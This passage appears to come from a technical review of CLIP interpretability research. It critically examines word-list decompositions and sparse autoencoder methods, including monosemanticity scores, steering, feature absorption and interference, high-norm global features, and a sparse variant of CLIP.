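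The lists often describe the images well. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, they combine "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For monarch butterflies, they include "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photographs of monarchs contain purple flowers. The lists consist mostly of nouns, which fits CLIP's bias towards objects, but the penalty on extra words may also contribute. Bhalla and colleagues point out that "lemon" is a shorter description than "yellow" and "fruit".

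Rebuilding each image's vector from 20 to 35 words lowered zero-shot accuracy from 67% to 66% on one set of scenes and from 92% to 83% on another set of photographs. Yet the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors built from 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing information to non-semantic content. CLIP does retain traces of cameras and image processing, but some of the missing information is meaningful. Adding ImageNet's category names to the vocabulary improved accuracy significantly, because one or two common words can't express "red-breasted merganser". A list of words also doesn't show which attribute belongs to which object.

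The difference between image and text directions could account for much of the rest. Suppose each concept's image direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 to its word's text direction, the average Lee and colleagues found for object categories, and all other pairs of directions are at right angles. A list with exactly the right words and weights would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.49 to the image embedding, but zero-shot classification would still rank the right word first. Accuracy can therefore be high and reconstruction poor even if the remainder isn't noise.

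Editing the lists has the expected effects. When the researchers set "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. On Waterbirds, removing words such as "forest" and "bamboo" raised a linear probe's accuracy on water birds against land backgrounds from 48% to 60%. Both classifiers used only the lists, not the part of the embedding that the words failed to capture. The experiments therefore show that the words carry usable information, but not that CLIP's original answers depended on it.

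A fixed vocabulary makes the lists readable, but its words may not be the units in which CLIP stores information. The alternative is to learn the directions from the activations and name them afterwards. But Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) emphasise in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so the choice of directions is ambiguous.

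## What sparse autoencoders recover from CLIP and what they miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in CLIP's activations without a list of words, so it could find concepts that no vocabulary contains. Its set of directions, called a dictionary, can miss information in the activations, split one concept among several features, or merge several concepts into one. Even when the features are sound, people can misname them. These failures need different remedies, and a low test score often doesn't show which one occurred.

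### Scoring features by the similarity of their images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on ImageNet photographs, using the class token from several layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14. Their SAEs keep about 20 active features per image and set the rest to zero. The researchers score each feature by how similar the images that activate it are. They rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, and DINOv2 supplies the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. If $a_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$, the monosemanticity score is the weighted average

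$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}.$$

(The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but a feature that rarely fires could then never reach the high scores it reports.)

The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 in every layer tested. With the simpler of two SAE designs, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the SAE had as many features as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 in every layer when it had 64 times as many. With the other design, the best feature at the smaller size scored between 0.83 and 0.86 in layers 11, 17 and 22.

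Much of this gap may come from the zeros in the sparse autoencoder's activations. Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 for 100 photographs of koalas and averages 0.3 for the other 49,900 images in a collection. Pairs of koala photographs then carry less than 0.01% of the total weight, so the neuron's score is almost the same as for random pairs of images. Setting its weaker activations to zero would raise the score sharply without changing which images activate it most. The top score of 1.00 is also weak evidence about typical features, because a feature that activates only for two near-identical photographs can reach it.

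People broadly agree with the score. In 1,000 questions, participants chose which of two sets of top-activating images was more focused on one concept, and 79.0% of the majority answers matched the score. Agreement ranged from 55.7% for the smallest differences in score to 93.5% for the largest. However, participants saw only top-activating images, which can leave out most of what a feature responds to.

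Pach and colleagues also propose averaging the score to judge a whole SAE, but this use is doubtful. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found that the average hardly differed between trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Comparing images with DINOv2 avoids CLIP's tendency to group photographs by their printed words, but it probably gives a low score to an abstract feature such as "accident", whose images look different from one another.

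### Accurate reconstruction and short descriptions

An SAE normally has to settle on one compromise between accurate reconstruction and few active features. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single SAE for several compromises at once. It rebuilds each embedding from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors,

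$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the reconstruction at level $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. They call this a Matryoshka SAE, after the nested Russian dolls. Pach and colleagues tested a design with the same name, but it nests fixed groups of features instead of the strongest features for each image.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on embeddings of captioned web images and tested them on ImageNet. The Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 features and more training weight on the smaller feature sets left 0.7% of the variance in ViT-L/14's embeddings unexplained. A linear probe made the same prediction from the original and rebuilt embeddings for 98.7% of images. An SAE that kept only 64 features per embedding during training left 17.2% of the variance unexplained, and the probe's predictions matched for 93.0% of images.

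The Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions lose little information, but they use many features. An average image activates about 17% of the SAE's features, or roughly 1,050 for an embedding of 768 numbers. A reader can keep only the strongest features, and the reconstruction improves steadily as more are added, whereas SAEs trained with a fixed limit on active features stop improving soon after they reach it. But a short list is less accurate than the reported results, which use all the active features.

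The researchers also measured how well the features preserve each embedding's nearest neighbours, and took good preservation as a sign that the features retain meaning. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE did better on this measure than trained ones. A random projection into many dimensions roughly preserves distances, so an SAE can preserve neighbours even if none of its features corresponds to a concept.

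### Naming features with text embeddings

Zaigrajew and colleagues name a feature by finding the word whose CLIP text embedding is closest to the feature's direction. They accept the name only if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.42 and is at least twice that of the next-best word, and they allow one concept per feature. Only 140 of the 6,144 features passed, including "smile", "Ireland" and "trio" (groups of three). When the autoencoder had four times as many features, only 121 passed.

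This count reflects the difficulty of naming features more than it reflects the SAE itself. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a clear feature for blue could fail because its two best-matching words score too similarly. The fixed threshold probably also rejects correct names, since image features and their matching text features often point in different directions.

The threshold also depends on how the researchers prepare the embeddings. The highest similarities were about 0.15 to 0.2 when they subtracted the SAE's learned offset from the text embeddings, but similarities for correct names exceeded 0.42 when they left it in. More than 95% of words kept the same best feature either way. The similarity score therefore doesn't directly measure how accurate a name is, and researchers need to test names on new images or by changing the feature.

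### How many features can be steered

Steering means setting a feature's activation to a chosen value and observing the effect on the output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) measured how strongly steering changes CLIP's output over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features from an SAE on layer 11, only 1,322 (11%) passed the paper's threshold for steerability, and about 100 were "perfectly" steerable. The other features may still represent something, but changing them one at a time has little effect on which words match the image.

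The researchers also compared features with the layer's neurons, using a quarter of each. The features could steer the output towards about 550 of the words and the neurons towards about 50. The strongest neurons worked as well as the strongest features, but there were far fewer of them. SAEs usually have many times more features than the layer has neurons, so part of the advantage probably comes from having more directions to try.

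Steering also works on language models that receive CLIP's patch vectors. Pach and colleagues put an SAE between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA, set one feature to the same value in every patch, and passed on the reconstructed vectors. They report that this can insert a concept into LLaVA's answer or suppress it, without changing the language model. Successful steering shows that the language model can use the feature's direction, but not that the feature normally affects answers this way, particularly if the chosen value is higher than real images produce.

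Zaigrajew and colleagues tested SAE features by raising their activations, sometimes to values that rarely occur in real images. They raised a "Germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then 30 for a photograph of an Irish police car, and the image search then also returned a German police car. Only 21 activations in this SAE exceeded 15 across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They also raised features of a face to see how a classifier's prediction of gender changed. "Bearded" and "glasses" moved it towards male, and "blonde" moved it towards female. This reveals associations in the classifier, but the effect could be much smaller in ordinary photographs.

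### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs against concepts that people had already labelled, using the 312 attributes in the CUB bird dataset, such as beak shape and breast pattern, and the 80 object categories in COCO. For each concept, they looked for the SAE feature whose firing best matched the labels by F1 score. This score is high only if the feature fires for most images with the concept and for few without it.

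Combinations of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did, which suggests that SAEs often split concepts. A combination counts as active if any of its features is active, so it can recover "dog" when the SAE has split the concept into breeds. But it can't recover "striped belly" from separate features for stripes and bellies, because it would activate for any stripe or any belly.

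Linear probes trained on CLIP's embeddings did much better than any of the SAEs. The embeddings therefore contain information about the concepts that a few SAE features don't capture. Some of this information may be missing from the dictionary, some may be spread over more features than the matching allows, and some may require weights that the either-or rule can't express. Training a probe on all the SAE's activations would help separate these explanations.

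A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, so the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They changed one attribute of a bird in 2,933 pairs and removed one type of object from a scene in 2,534. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is

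$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the added attribute's features fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, as they should.

For SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings, larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. On bird images, an SAE with a fixed number of active features matched the labels best with 2,048 features, but its response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They trained their SAEs only on the training images in CUB and COCO, so this advice may not apply to SAEs trained on millions of images. On CUB, two of the four designs became worse at reconstructing new images as their dictionaries grew,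 a sign of overfitting.

The edits also switched features matched to unchanged attributes on or off, in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider this low, but at the bird rate, someone reading the features would often see changes that nobody made. The image generator may have caused some of these changes. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about one in ten.

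A low score can have different causes. The feature that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, even one without a visible ball, so it had merged the object with its setting. The features matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they did not tie the colour to the body part. None of the four most strongly activating images for "purple underparts" showed the attribute, probably because it was too rare for the SAE to learn. For "striped breast", most of the images did show the attribute, but some of the human labels were wrong.

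### Why two SAEs can learn different features

Suppose all photographs of animals contain an "animal" direction $\mathbf{a}$, and those of dogs also contain a "dog" direction $\mathbf{d}$ at right angles to it. A photograph of a cat then has the activation $\mathbf{a}$, and one of a dog has $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$. A dictionary with the directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ can rebuild both exactly. A dictionary with $\mathbf{a}$ and $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt{2}$ can too, but this second dictionary needs only one feature for the dog. Its activations for the dog add up to 1.41 instead of 2, so the usual sparsity penalty is lower.

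In this dictionary, the feature along $\mathbf{a}$ fires for every animal except dogs, a fault called feature absorption. No information is missing, but anyone who names the feature "animal" will wrongly expect it to fire for dogs. If an SAE can use two features per image and has no other penalty, both dictionaries give the same training loss, so its random starting weights may determine which one it learns.

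According to Rocchi and colleagues, earlier studies found that, in practice, small changes in an SAE's starting weights, size or sparsity can produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, also cite several studies in which repeated training runs gave different features. Lee and colleagues found partial agreement when they compared SAEs trained on the same modality. A feature that recurs across several training runs is therefore better evidence about CLIP than one that appears once, although all the runs could share a bias such as absorption.

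Rocchi and colleagues compared SAE features with those of concept bottleneck models, which predict human-chosen concepts and then classify the image from those predictions. They tested ordinary image classifiers and DINOv2, not CLIP. The table gives their results for DINOv2. Predictability is the share of variance in the human-chosen concepts that a linear map can predict from all the SAE's activations. The match between individual features and concepts is an average correlation. Coverage measures how much of the concept directions the SAE can rebuild by adding its own directions together.

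| Images | SAE | Predictability | Individual match | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | Untrained | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| CUB birds | Trained | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| CUB birds | Untrained | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The trained SAEs retain most of the information about the concepts but spread it over many features. On birds, an untrained SAE predicts the concepts almost as well, so high predictability isn't evidence that training found the right features. Coverage is higher without training, because random directions spread out and can be combined to reach almost any direction. The human-chosen concepts are also incomplete, so a feature that matches none of them may still be a real part of the representation.

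### When overlapping features interfere

Zaigrajew and colleagues measure how well their SAEs separate concepts by the average cosine similarity between feature directions, which they report as 0.002 to 0.003. But 6,144 features form about 19 million pairs, so many pairs could overlap strongly even with an average near zero. The average also doesn't show whether overlapping features are ever active together.

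Costa and Tolooshams measure both. For features with unit directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ and activations $z_i$ and $z_j$, they define the effective interference as

$$I_{ij}=(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of images in which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations in those images. If the directions for "lion" and "penguin" have a similarity of 0.5 but the features are never active together, their interference is zero. If "beach" and "sand" have a similarity of 0.3 but are active together in 2% of images, with an average product of 10, their interference is 0.06.

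When the value is positive, the two contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction. This can be useful if the concepts are related, but it complicates editing. Removing "sand" from the vector for a beach photograph also removes part of its component along the "beach" direction.

The design of the SAE affects which overlaps remain. Costa and Tolooshams show that an SAE with no bias terms that uses the same unit-length directions to read and rebuild activations tends to make features that fire together perpendicular. Its training puts little pressure on features that never fire together to separate. Adding bias terms, or using separate directions for reading and rebuilding, lets helpful overlaps remain. The experiments used a small language model and handwritten digits, so they don't show how much interference occurs in SAEs trained on CLIP.

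### Features that depend on the whole image

A feature labelled "dog" may respond to a patch of fur or to evidence from the whole photograph. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this difference information scope. They trained SAEs on the final patch vectors of three CLIP models and tested each feature on its five strongest images. They made two crops of each image, shifted by one patch in each direction. The area the crops share contains identical pixels, so a feature that depends only on local content should be active in the same places within that area in both crops.

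The researchers turn each feature's activations over the shared area into a map that sums to 1. They then calculate the smallest average distance that activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, known as the earth mover's distance. For feature $j$, the contextual dependency score is

$$\text{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big),$$

where $M^{(m)}_{j,1}$ and $M^{(m)}_{j,2}$ are the maps for the two crops of image $m$, and $D$ is the length of the shared area's diagonal in patches. Most features scored low. The researchers set a threshold for each model and treated features above it as global, which gave 15% of features in ViT-L/14 and 29% in ViT-B/16.

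Global features are active mostly in a few patch vectors that are unusually long. Earlier work had found that these high-norm tokens often appear in uniform background areas, lose most of the detail of their own patch and store information about the whole image. In ViT-L/14, the combined activation of the global features averaged 172 in high-norm tokens and 2.7 in the others. The positions of high-norm tokens also change easily. Shifting the image by one patch moved the class token's attention to them by an average of 4.4 patch widths, compared with 1.3 for its attention to the other patches.

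A heatmap can therefore highlight the wrong part of an image. If a patch of empty sky holds a summary of a photograph of a dog, a feature for dogs may be strongest in the sky, and someone who trusted the heatmap might name the feature "sky" even though it represents dogs. A simple check is to shift the crop by one patch. If the highlight jumps elsewhere, it doesn't mark the location of the evidence. This instability alone doesn't prove that a feature is global, because the highlight of an erratic or meaningless feature would also move, so the link with high-norm tokens is better evidence.

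Ro and colleagues tested what the two groups do by subtracting each group's contribution from the patch vectors and training new linear probes. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and, for labelling the parts of a scene, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, both in per cent.

| Model and test | Original | Global features removed | Local features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
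| ViT-B/16, scene regions | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| ViT-L/14, scene regions | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, ImageNet | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, scene regions | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Local features are necessary for labelling regions, but the classification results are less clear, since removing either group of features raised accuracy in the model with 336-pixel images. Subtracting a group also leaves behind whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which was 17.6% of the variance in ViT-L/14, so the 78.3% accuracy without local features may come partly from information the SAE missed.

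Ro and colleagues found the same division in SigLIP 2, in DINOv2 and in DeiT3, a transformer trained on class labels. High-norm tokens and global features therefore don't depend on training with captions, and they complicate heatmaps for many kinds of vision transformer.

### Building sparsity into contrastive training

SAEs have to recover sparse features from a model that was not designed to produce them. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead. It widens the final embeddings of both encoders by a factor of 72, from 768 to 55,296 entries, and applies ReLU so that no entry is negative. It trains the model with the usual contrastive loss, without a reconstruction term or a sparsity penalty.

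In ordinary CLIP, rotating all image and text embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged, so nothing ties a concept to one coordinate. Applying ReLU to the embeddings removes most of this freedom, because most rotations would make some entries negative. With no negative entries, two embeddings have a similarity of zero only if they share no active entries. Training therefore encourages the model to give unrelated subjects different coordinates.

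The researchers trained ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. They also controlled sparsity by setting a minimum temperature during training, 0.02 for one model and 0.025 for a sparser one. The original CLIP used a minimum of 0.01. The table compares these models with an ordinary CLIP model from the same study. Accuracy is in per cent, and retrieval is the share of COCO captions for which the right image ranked first.

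| Model | Active entries | ImageNet | Average of six classification tests | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 78.0 | 75.1 | 45.5 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.66% | 77.1 | 75.6 | 43.7 |
| Sparser version | 0.47% | 77.0 | 75.1 | 41.8 |

Sparsity barely reduced classification accuracy but clearly lowered retrieval performance. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly capture an image's main subject, while COCO captions often mention several. The wider final layer also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Even the sparser model has about 340 active entries for an average ImageNet photograph, so its descriptions are still long.

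Most features are active for both images and text, so the researchers name them by putting 98,619 words through the text encoder and finding which words activate each feature most. A "dog" feature responds to photographs, logos and the written word. A "British" feature responds to currency, buildings and food in images, but mostly to city names in text. A feature's name can also change during training, as when one changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham".

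These names avoid the mismatch between an SAE's image directions and CLIP's text embeddings, but they can still be too narrow or too broad. As a numerical check, the researchers calculated clarity scores by comparing the images that activate each feature. On ImageNet, the average was 0.559 for the sparser model and about 0.52 for two published SAEs, against a dataset baseline of 0.485. At least one of those SAEs was trained on the much smaller ViT-B/32, so the training method may not explain the gap. Printed words can also inflate the score.

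Qin and colleagues tested the names they had given to features by changing those features in a vision-language model built on the sparser encoder. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they set the features most strongly linked to the correct category name to zero and raised those for another category chosen at random. They then asked the model to name the image's main subject. Its answers shifted away from the correct name and towards the new one. Raising many features strongly often produced abnormally long answers, so for their examples they changed only one or two features, and only moderately.

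This is good evidence that the names of the raised features predict their effect, at least for ImageNet categories. The evidence for the suppressed features is weaker, because an answer that names one main subject has to move away from the old category as it moves towards the new one. The shift away did grow as the researchers raised the new features further. A proper test of suppression would set features to zero without raising others, and compare the result with removing equally active features that have unrelated names. The researchers also intervened on a newly trained encoder, whose features may not exist as separate directions in an ordinary CLIP model.
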